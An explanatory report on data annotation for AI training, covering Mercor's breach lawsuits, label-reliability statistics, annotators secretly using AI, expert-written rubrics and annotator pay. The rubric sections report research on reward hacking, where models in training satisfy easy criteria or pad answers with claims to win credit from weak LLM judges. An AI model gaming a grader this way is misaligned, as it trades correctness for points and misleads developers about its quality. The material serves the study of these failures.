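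Contractors began suing on 1 April, the day after Mercor's announcement. They filed five class actions within a week, and the Wall Street Journal counted at least seven by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs' claims include negligence, breach of privacy and breach of implied contract, and they seek money and court orders against Mercor, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

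Lisa Gill, who sued on behalf of the 40,000 people, alleges that Mercor did not require a second login step, encrypt sensitive data or watch for suspicious activity. NaTivia Esson, a contractor for a year, says she had to send in a tax form with her personal details each time she received new work.

The broadest case, filed in Texas by Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, also names both the company behind LiteLLM and Delve, a firm that had certified LiteLLM's security. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, that Mercor's monitoring software took screenshots that captured other companies' secrets, and that Mercor passed this material to model developers for training. Another suit accuses Mercor of sharing applicants' background checks with partners, according to BHRRC's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. No court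 had found any defendant liable when compliancehub.wiki reviewed the first five cases.

Damages may be small compared with Mercor's revenue. Settlements in US data breach cases between 2018 and 2021 typically paid $1 to $5 per person. At those rates, a settlement covering 40,000 people would total at most $200,000. According to compliancehub.wiki, Mercor could pay more than usual because the stolen data was unusually sensitive.

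Losing a big client would probably cost Mercor more. Meta had still not resumed work by July, but Mercor was earning revenue at twice the rate it had at the start of the year, so other clients had more than made up for the loss. When Foody announced the new funding in November, he didn't mention the breach. Developers evidently decided they needed the professionals more than they feared another leak, or that other vendors were no safer.

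## How labels are checked for reliability

A developer can't check every label it buys without paying for the work twice. Vendors and developers therefore test annotators, compare their answers, and use the results to estimate how reliable the labels are.

### Questions with known answers

Vendors can mix gold questions, whose correct answers they already know, into an annotator's ordinary work and drop people who get too many wrong. Attention checks are a simpler version, in which the item itself tells the annotator which label to choose. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three among every 30 posts and excluded the labels of anyone who failed two. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but not people who read carefully and misunderstand the task.

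Short tests are also inaccurate. If a test has ten yes-or-no gold questions and a pass mark of eight, an annotator who guesses passes about 5% of the time, one who is right 60% of the time passes 17% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time fails 32% of the time. Longer tests are more accurate, but the vendor pays for every answer and must first establish which answers are correct. Preference comparisons often have no correct answer, so they work as gold questions only when one response is obviously worse.

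### Several people per item

The next check is to give the same item to several people and take the majority answer. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. Five annotators would reach 94%. Because each extra label adds less, some projects buy more only when the first few people disagree. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), three annotators settled 92% of the tasks, and the other 8% went to additional people.

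Annotators don't make their mistakes independently. Some items are hard for everybody, and because annotators follow the same guidelines, a misleading sentence in them can lead everyone to the same wrong answer. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that the examples in crowdworkers' instructions tend to repeat a few short phrases, which then turn up in the data the workers write.

Suppose the guidelines mislead everyone on 10% of items, and each annotator makes independent mistakes on another 10%. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is now right only 87% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 90%.

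A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of annotators and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine LLM judges from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent.

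By the same measure, ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes on three datasets. This comparison somewhat favours people, because human answers also defined what was correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a slightly better figure for LLM judges, 3.5 votes for ten judges. By either estimate, a developer who replaces five annotators with five models gets far fewer than five independent votes.

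### Agreement statistics

Developers often don't know the right answers, so they measure how often annotators agree. The raw percentage can be misleading because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two annotators each accept 70% of a set of responses and reject the rest, and they agree on 80% of the responses. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of responses and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which means the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

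Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of items, whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the items are acceptable, but it falls to 0.25 if 95% are acceptable, because chance agreement is much higher.

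In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded answers from five models. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Percent agreement and kappa differed most for two small models that got only about one answer in seven right.

Neither measure shows whether the labels are correct. Two annotators who make the same mistake still agree, and a vendor can raise agreement by writing stricter guidelines even if those guidelines are wrong.

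### Settling disagreements

When annotators disagree, many projects have an adjudicator, usually someone more experienced, make the final decision. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators judged whether research reports covered required points, and a third annotator decided the disputed cases. Other projects ask the annotators to discuss their disagreements. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), this raised agreement on report rankings from 63% to about 85%.

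The higher agreement found after adjudication doesn't measure reliability, since annotators may give way to a confident colleague. *DRBench Pro* reports the more useful figure, a kappa of 0.84 from before adjudication. In an extreme case, *DeliChess* (2026), trainee annotators matched the reference labels 65% of the time at first and 92% after seeing those labels. The paper warns against reading the second figure as independent agreement. Buyers should ask vendors whether the agreement they quote was measured before or after annotators saw other labels or discussed their own.

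### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, where nobody may know the "true" response either. In outline, it works like this:

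1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is, say, "harmful" or "harmless".
3. Use those rates, and how common each label is, to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the result overturns the majority. In terms of harmful responses, 20% of all responses are harmful, and three annotators vote on one of them:

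| Annotator | Flags a harmful response | Flags a harmless response | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

If the response is harmful, annotators 1 and 2 were right and annotator 3 missed it, which happens 10% of the time. Since 20% of responses are harmful, the probability of this combination is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If the response is harmless, annotators 1 and 2 raised false alarms and annotator 3 was right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the response is harmful is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three annotators labeled it harmful. It would still be only 34% if harmful and harmless responses were equally common.

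The method gives no weight to annotators who answer at random. It can also use labels from a biased annotator, such as one who flags far too many items as harmful, because that person's rare "harmless" votes are informative.

However, the method assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If most of them make the same mistake, it treats the shared mistake as the true answer and rates annotators who disagreed as less reliable. When Kohli applied it to the nine LLM judges, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On the dataset where it helped most, it closed only about a tenth of the gap to independent voting.

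### How often people agree

Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. Specialists haven't agreed more often since. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, and in *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians chose between models' answers on medical cases. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of chatbot responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own choices after three days. In *MKA* (2026), specialists checked professional work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria instead of stating a preference.

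| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT annotators | 73% |
| *GDPval*, professionals | 71% |
| *MedSonor*, physicians | 60% |
| MultiPref, two experts | 50% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person three days later | 68% |
| *MKA*, pass-or-fail criteria | 99.8% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because some studies let people call a tie, which gives them more ways to disagree. The *MedSonor* figure is also imprecise. Its physicians had only 18 comparisons in common, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. But agreement is higher on narrow criteria than on preferences by far more than these differences could explain. That is one reason to break a vague judgement into a rubric, though people can agree on whether a response meets each criterion even when the rubric uses the wrong criteria.

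LLM judges come close to these rates and sometimes exceed them. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with professionals 66% of the time. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested LLM judges on five clinical tasks. Some matched the physicians' agreement on individual tasks, but none did on all five. Across 14 papers, LLMs agreed with the human coders more than crowdworkers did, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, averaged 0.33 for LLMs and 0.20 for crowdworkers.

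The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Reflection's preference judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. A judge can do this just by predicting the more popular response. If 70% of people prefer the first response in every pair, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the first response agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Better evidence is that Reflection's judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

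### Noise or real differences

Developers have traditionally treated disagreement as error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does too, citing theoretical work showing that a moderate amount of label noise need not stop a model from learning. The fact that people are inconsistent in their own choices supports this view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a response slightly better chose it again only 59% of the time, compared with 74% for strong preferences. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

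Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently months later. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of the changes. Still, the result shows that removing inconsistent annotators can change what a model learns to call harmful.

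Others argue that annotators often disagree because they have different values or read the text differently, and that a majority vote discards the minority's answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to specialists. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 cases where medical values conflict. Any two physicians agreed on between 38% and 82% of the cases. More training wouldn't obviously settle whether a patient's wishes should outweigh a likely benefit.

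These studies rarely rule out noise, however. Each physician answered each case only once, so nobody knows how many would give the same answers again. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) bases its argument on hate-speech labels, but acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers has a similar weakness. Of the items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Chance alone could produce that rate. If each of the four people independently preferred the better response 80% of the time, the groups would pick opposite winners on 11% of such items.

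A third explanation is a badly written question. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines 48 cases in which people had rejected an automated scorer's label. The scorer was wrong in 12, and nearly all the rest came from ambiguity in the rubric. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so their labels can differ even if each annotator is consistent.

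Developers could separate these causes of disagreement by asking some annotators the same question again a few days later. Annotators who change their answers are adding noise. If they give the same answers, the developer can ask how they understood the question, and rewrite it if they understood it differently. Any disagreement that remains probably reflects a real difference between the annotators. Few public datasets allow this kind of analysis. Of the four that Jha considered, one had only one annotator per conversation and another had discarded the annotators' identities.

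A minority's preference can still disappear from a model's outputs when its votes are kept in the training data. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a reward model trained on every vote will score short answers only slightly higher, but a developer who then selects the highest-scoring output will get a short answer every time. Reflection's method removes dissent earlier, when it computes the labels. It labels each pair with the average of the three most similar ratings out of five, which guards against careless annotators but also discards the ratings of two people who consistently disagree with the other three.

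### Annotators who use AI

All of these checks assume that a person produced the label. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found significantly more AI-written answers in those conducted after 2022.

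Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The problem extends to work for leading developers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Internal rules on such projects forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The ban on detectors may be meant to keep confidential text from outside companies, but it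 also stops honest contractors from checking whether their writing would look suspicious.

Vendors publish little about how they detect AI use by annotators, though monitoring software such as Mercor's could show when someone opens a chatbot. Researchers block copying and pasting, block browsers controlled by AI agents, or flag people who select and copy the text of a question. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 cited a typical AI writing style and 28 cited unusually fast work. Others looked for formatting symbols or very similar answers. Only five used automated detectors, which become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text.

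Honest annotators can trigger most of these signals. A professional may write fluently and work quickly, and annotators who follow the same template will produce similar answers. When cheating is uncommon, many of the answers flagged by even a fairly good detector will be honest. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 30% of all answers are AI-written, about one in eight flagged answers is human-written. If only 5% are AI-written, more than half of the flagged answers are human-written.

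Researchers penalize workers on this evidence anyway. Seventeen of the 44 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and seven reported measures such as withholding payment. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting.

When annotators submit text written by a model, the developer most obviously wastes money, since it could have generated the same text itself for much less. The data also becomes more uniform, because models' answers resemble one another more than people's do. A model trained on this data may learn another model's habits and mistakes as if they were human preferences.

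The usual checks may not reveal that annotators are using language models, and could even give those annotators higher scores. Language models can pass attention checks, and they agree with human coders more than crowdworkers do. If three annotators paste in answers from similar models, their agreement goes up, and the Dawid-Skene method would probably rate them as the most accurate annotators on the project. Reflection relies on fresh human labels as its main defence against a reward model that has drifted away from what people want. If those labels secretly come from another model, that model could share the reward model's errors, and the comparison would miss them.

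## What domain experts write and how it is used

Programs can't check most work in law, medicine, finance or writing, and an annotator without the right training may miss a serious mistake. Developers therefore pay specialists to show what a good answer contains by writing difficult questions with answers, worked demonstrations and rubrics.

Questions with short answers are the easiest to use because a program can check the model's answer against the expert's. This works for physics problems and tax calculations, but few professional tasks have a single number as their answer.

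Experts write worked demonstrations, such as a finished contract or a budget in a spreadsheet, which developers use for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI collected similar material for *GDPval*, but to test models. Each of the 1,320 tasks pairs a request with a professional's finished work, and a task takes an experienced person seven hours on average. Demonstrations become less useful as models catch up with the people who write them. In 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

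A rubric is also more useful than a demonstration for reinforcement learning, because it can score any number of different answers to the same request. A demonstration shows only one good answer, and a model may produce another.

### Writing a rubric

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how specialists wrote atomic rubrics for 1,000 training prompts, mostly about business writing and scheduling:

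1. An expert writes a realistic request and a reference answer.
2. The expert reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants, and why.
3. The expert writes 10 to 40 criteria.
4. The expert grades the reference answer by hand, checks whether an LLM judge reaches the same verdicts, and rewords any ambiguous criteria.
5. The expert edits the answer so that a verdict should change, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.
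6. A second expert reviews the result, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

Step 2 guards against reading a request too literally. In one example, a user fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A carelessly written rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

In step 3, the experts tried to make each rubric item as small as possible while keeping it meaningful on its own. Splitting items further can reward wrong answers. For example, if a rubric for a question about a court deadline separately checks that the answer names a date, includes the year and gives the right date, an answer with the wrong date and a year would earn two-thirds of the credit.

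Steps 4 and 5 catch wording that a person would understand but a judge might not. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart", so the author had to define alliteration as repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to step 2 and had annotators write criteria before seeing any answers. Two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept what they agreed on. Reading models' answers first shows an expert which mistakes to look for, but it could also tie the rubric to how those particular models tend to answer.

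### Scoring an answer

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +3 | No |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | +2 | Yes |
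| Tells the user to skip a dose of warfarin | −4 | Yes |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, add up the points and divide by the total of the positive ones:

score = (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3

They set negative results to 0, so an answer that only suggests paracetamol and skipping a dose scores 0 instead of −0.2.

The score depends on the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives one that also awards points for avoiding a penalty and divides by the sum of the points' absolute values. Under it, the same answer would score 7/14, or 0.5, and a blank page would score 4/14, or 0.29.

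Adding up points also lets an answer make up for a serious fault. In the example, an answer that meets all three positive criteria but tells the user to skip a dose scores 0.6. A safe answer that only warns about bleeding scores 0.5, so training would favour the dangerous one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how models can exploit this by satisfying easy criteria instead of a critical one. One alternative is to group criteria and award the points only if the answer meets all of them. The expert could also raise the penalty to −10, which would bring the dangerous answer's score down to 0.

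An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch send every criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a favorable verdict on one doesn't influence the next. The judge marks the criterion as met, not met or impossible to assess, and gives a short reason. With 19 criteria and eight answers, each prompt takes 152 requests. Mahmoud and colleagues save compute by putting the whole rubric into one request.

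A model can misapply a rubric even when the rubric's questions are narrow. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash apply rubrics to students' answers in a chemistry course. It agreed with the human graders on 78% of 819 verdicts, or 81% when the prompt included five graded examples. A small model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task reached about 87%.

Developers can use the scores to select data or as a reward. If four answers to a prompt score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, rejection sampling might keep only the answer that scored 0.9 for fine-tuning. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each score with the group's average, here 0.6, and makes the two answers above it more likely and the two below it less likely.

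Because a rubric gives partial credit, this comparison can still rank a model's attempts when all of them fail. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight of its attempts at a prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model then learns nothing from that prompt.

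### What training on expert rubrics achieved

Mehta and colleagues used about 900 of their prompts to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On held-out prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. On AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following that Meta developed with different rubric writers, it passed 36.6% of tasks, up from 28.2%. It also improved by 10.1 points on a test of longer conversations, although every training prompt was a single message. This may be because keeping track of 19 requirements in one message takes much the same skill as remembering them over several.

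All the paper's authors work at Surge AI, a vendor that sells this kind of data. They report a single training run and did not train the same model with model-written rubrics for comparison. The closest comparison is from Meta's researchers, who gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with human-written prompts and model-written rubrics. They started from a different model and trained it differently, so the 1.7-point gap between the two results is weak evidence about who should write the rubrics.

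A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* had more modest results. Rao and Callison-Burch trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 AdvancedIF prompts with expert rubrics. Its average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The fall could be noise because there was only one run, but it is a reason to keep testing a model during training instead of assuming that more passes will help.

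On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. This somewhat overstates the improvement because the researchers chose the checkpoint using the same prompts. When a different judge graded new answers, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, tried to use less expert time in training a model that rewrites a user's question into a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's intent, naming the important entities, being specific and being well formed. Before training, the researchers checked that a judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had. The training reward combined the rubric score with a measure of how well the search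 worked.

With this reward, the search put a correct document among its top three results for 74.0% of questions, compared with 68.0% with a pass-or-fail reward and 71.9% with the original, unrewritten questions. The gain over the original questions, about two points, is a fairer estimate of the benefit than the six-point gain over the pass-or-fail reward. The benefit comes from general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones.

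In this experiment, the experts apparently helped by showing the model which differences between attempts mattered, more than by making scores differ more often. The search measure alone gave different scores within 41% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward, and adding the expert rubric raised that only to about 44%. Yet the search measure alone did no better than leaving the questions unchanged, and the whole two-point gain came from adding the rubric.

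### How often experts are wrong

An expert's mistake can do more harm than a crowdworker's because few people can spot it. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions from 2023, is an example of careful checking. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer each question and suggested changes. The writer then revised the question, and another specialist tried the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with full access to the web, each spending more than half an hour on average.

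On GPQA, specialists chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes they later recognised. About a quarter of their answers therefore differed from the writer's with no clear mistake identified. People from outside the field scored 34%, when guessing would give 25%. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most developers report, consists mainly of questions that both specialists got right and most outsiders got wrong.

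Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from academics in many fields, had weaker checks. Reviewers did not have to verify an author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's organisers then commissioned a review of a similar group of questions and put the figure at about 18%. Either rate would be a serious problem in training data, because the model would lose reward for answering those questions correctly.

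*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's defects by where they occur. Some questions omit information needed to determine the answer, and later theoretical results have invalidated others. Some answers are incomplete or contradict the question writer's own solution. A developer can correct an answer without changing the question, but a question with missing conditions may have no right answer.

The organisers probably made the problem worse by selecting questions that leading models had failed, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong answer, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 bad questions and 190 good ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. A developer who pays experts only for questions that its model can't answer runs the same risk.

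*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics project with checks aimed at this problem. Contributors had to write out a full solution, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw during the evaluation. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the question. Contributors later looked through one another's questions, a language model reviewed each one, and the authors rechecked every question that no model had solved.

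Open-ended work has no answer key, so errors show up as disagreement. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models' verdicts on medical and scientific criteria with those of human graders and found F1 scores, averaged over "met" and "not met", of 79–81 out of 100. They say this is within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and on a similar set for other professions. A physician who applies another physician's criteria therefore reaches a different verdict fairly often.

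*GDPval* shows how much expert work it takes to reduce such errors. Its professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and each task went through about five human reviews, with revisions in between. Graders took more than an hour to compare two pieces of finished work. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, grading one model would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

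### Rubrics written by models

A model can write thousands of rubrics in the time an expert needs to write one. Mahmoud and colleagues took rubrics for about 36,000 medical and scientific prompts from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. By comparison, HealthBench covers 5,000 conversations, and Mehta and colleagues' training set covers 1,000 prompts.

Training on model-written rubrics also works. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,460 science questions from RubricHub. Its score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, rose from 64.5 to 69.4, while reinforcement learning without rubrics left it at 64.3. Fine-tuning on 606 demonstrations also reached 69.4, but scored lower than rubric training did on three other tests.

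Huang and colleagues then improved on the plain rubric reward by grouping criteria from different questions into six abilities, such as explaining a mechanism or weighing evidence. During training, their method identified the model's weakest ability on each question, prompted the model for some answers that used it, and gave extra credit for those improvements. This raised the ResearchQA score to 71.9. On new questions from RubricHub itself, the gain over the plain reward was only 0.08 points.

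*ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, had a model write the tasks as well as the rubrics. The model had to consult a tool, such as a search engine, before writing any criterion that depended on the tool's output. It earned the most reward for tasks that the model in training solved about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests rose from 0.267 to 0.358. The team made two of the tests itself, with experts calibrating the rubrics, but the model also improved on the other two.

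*RubricBench* gives the strongest evidence for human criteria. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, and a judge has to pick the one that people preferred. Seven models judged the pairs with rubrics they had written themselves and then with rubrics written by people:

| Judge's rubric | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39–57% |
| Written by the judge | 47–60% |
| Written by people | 73–85% |

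The researchers chose hard pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. The number of criteria doesn't explain the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with two criteria taken at random from the human rubric, compared with 58% with its own full rubric. Generating more rubrics or revising them several times barely helped.

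The models often missed unstated conditions. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so rewarded an answer that assumed 3%. On safety questions, judges using rubrics they had written themselves were right about 25–39% of the time, largely because they hadn't included criteria for refusing. With human rubrics, they were right around 90% of the time.

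Many of the questions in *RubricBench* need no professional training, so it mostly compares models with people in general rather than with specialists. *RubricRAG* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with specialists because it compares model-generated rubrics with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The generated rubrics captured some of the general intent but lacked the clinical detail. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions brought its own closer to the physicians', which suggests that one expert's work can improve rubrics for many other prompts.

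### Satisfying the letter of a rubric

A model in training learns to do whatever earns points, even when the judge awards them by mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data vendor Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge and regularly checked the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end of training. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

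In about a third of the errors, the criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In others, the judge gave credit for a claim the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. The better judge made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

These checks need expensive judges, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They had it write answers with the rubric, then measured how much probability it gave those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

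A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Three leading models compared medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained using the better judge. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they did not have it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

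Only LLMs judged these answers, so they could be wrong about which were better. But LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones, which makes their judgments more believable.

The likely cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. It is easy to list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. A model can therefore gain points by adding claims, true or not. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, correctness and things to avoid made up 22.5% of the weight. Even so, judges with and without those rubrics disagreed in the same way, so having experts write the rubrics doesn't remove the problem.

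It also doesn't happen every time. The answers in *Autorubric* were a third shorter by the best checkpoint, and Mehta and colleagues found no general decline in quality in a sample of answers they read from before and after training. The sample is limited evidence from a company with an interest in the result, but the rubrics had gone through the checks in steps 4 and 5, which should make a judge harder to exploit.

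Researchers are trying to fix rubrics both before and during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while preserving the original rubric's intent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. It also uses questions unlike those in training to track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects.

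None of these experiments trained the same model on the same prompts once with expert rubrics and once with model-written ones, so the size of the experts' advantage in training is still unknown. Until someone does, a developer with a limited budget would probably do best to let models draft the long lists of things an answer should include. Specialists could then add the unstated conditions, correct the facts and write the penalties.

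## Pay, working conditions and the law

Annotators earn from less than $2 an hour to more than $150, depending mostly on where they live and what qualifications a project needs. Vendors rarely promise a set amount of work at either end of the range.

### What annotators earn

The best-known pay figures for outsourced work come from Kenya. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama had paid workers there between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label text for OpenAI. They read descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a detector to screen such text from ChatGPT's output and help remove it from future training data.

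OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home 11–16%. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the rate also covered infrastructure, managers and quality checks. TIME had seen internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. This is good evidence about one project from 2021 and 2022, but not about what Kenyan annotators earn in general.

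Much annotation still takes place in lower-wage countries. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, examined 30 vendors that supply large technology companies. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but many vendors recruit worldwide.

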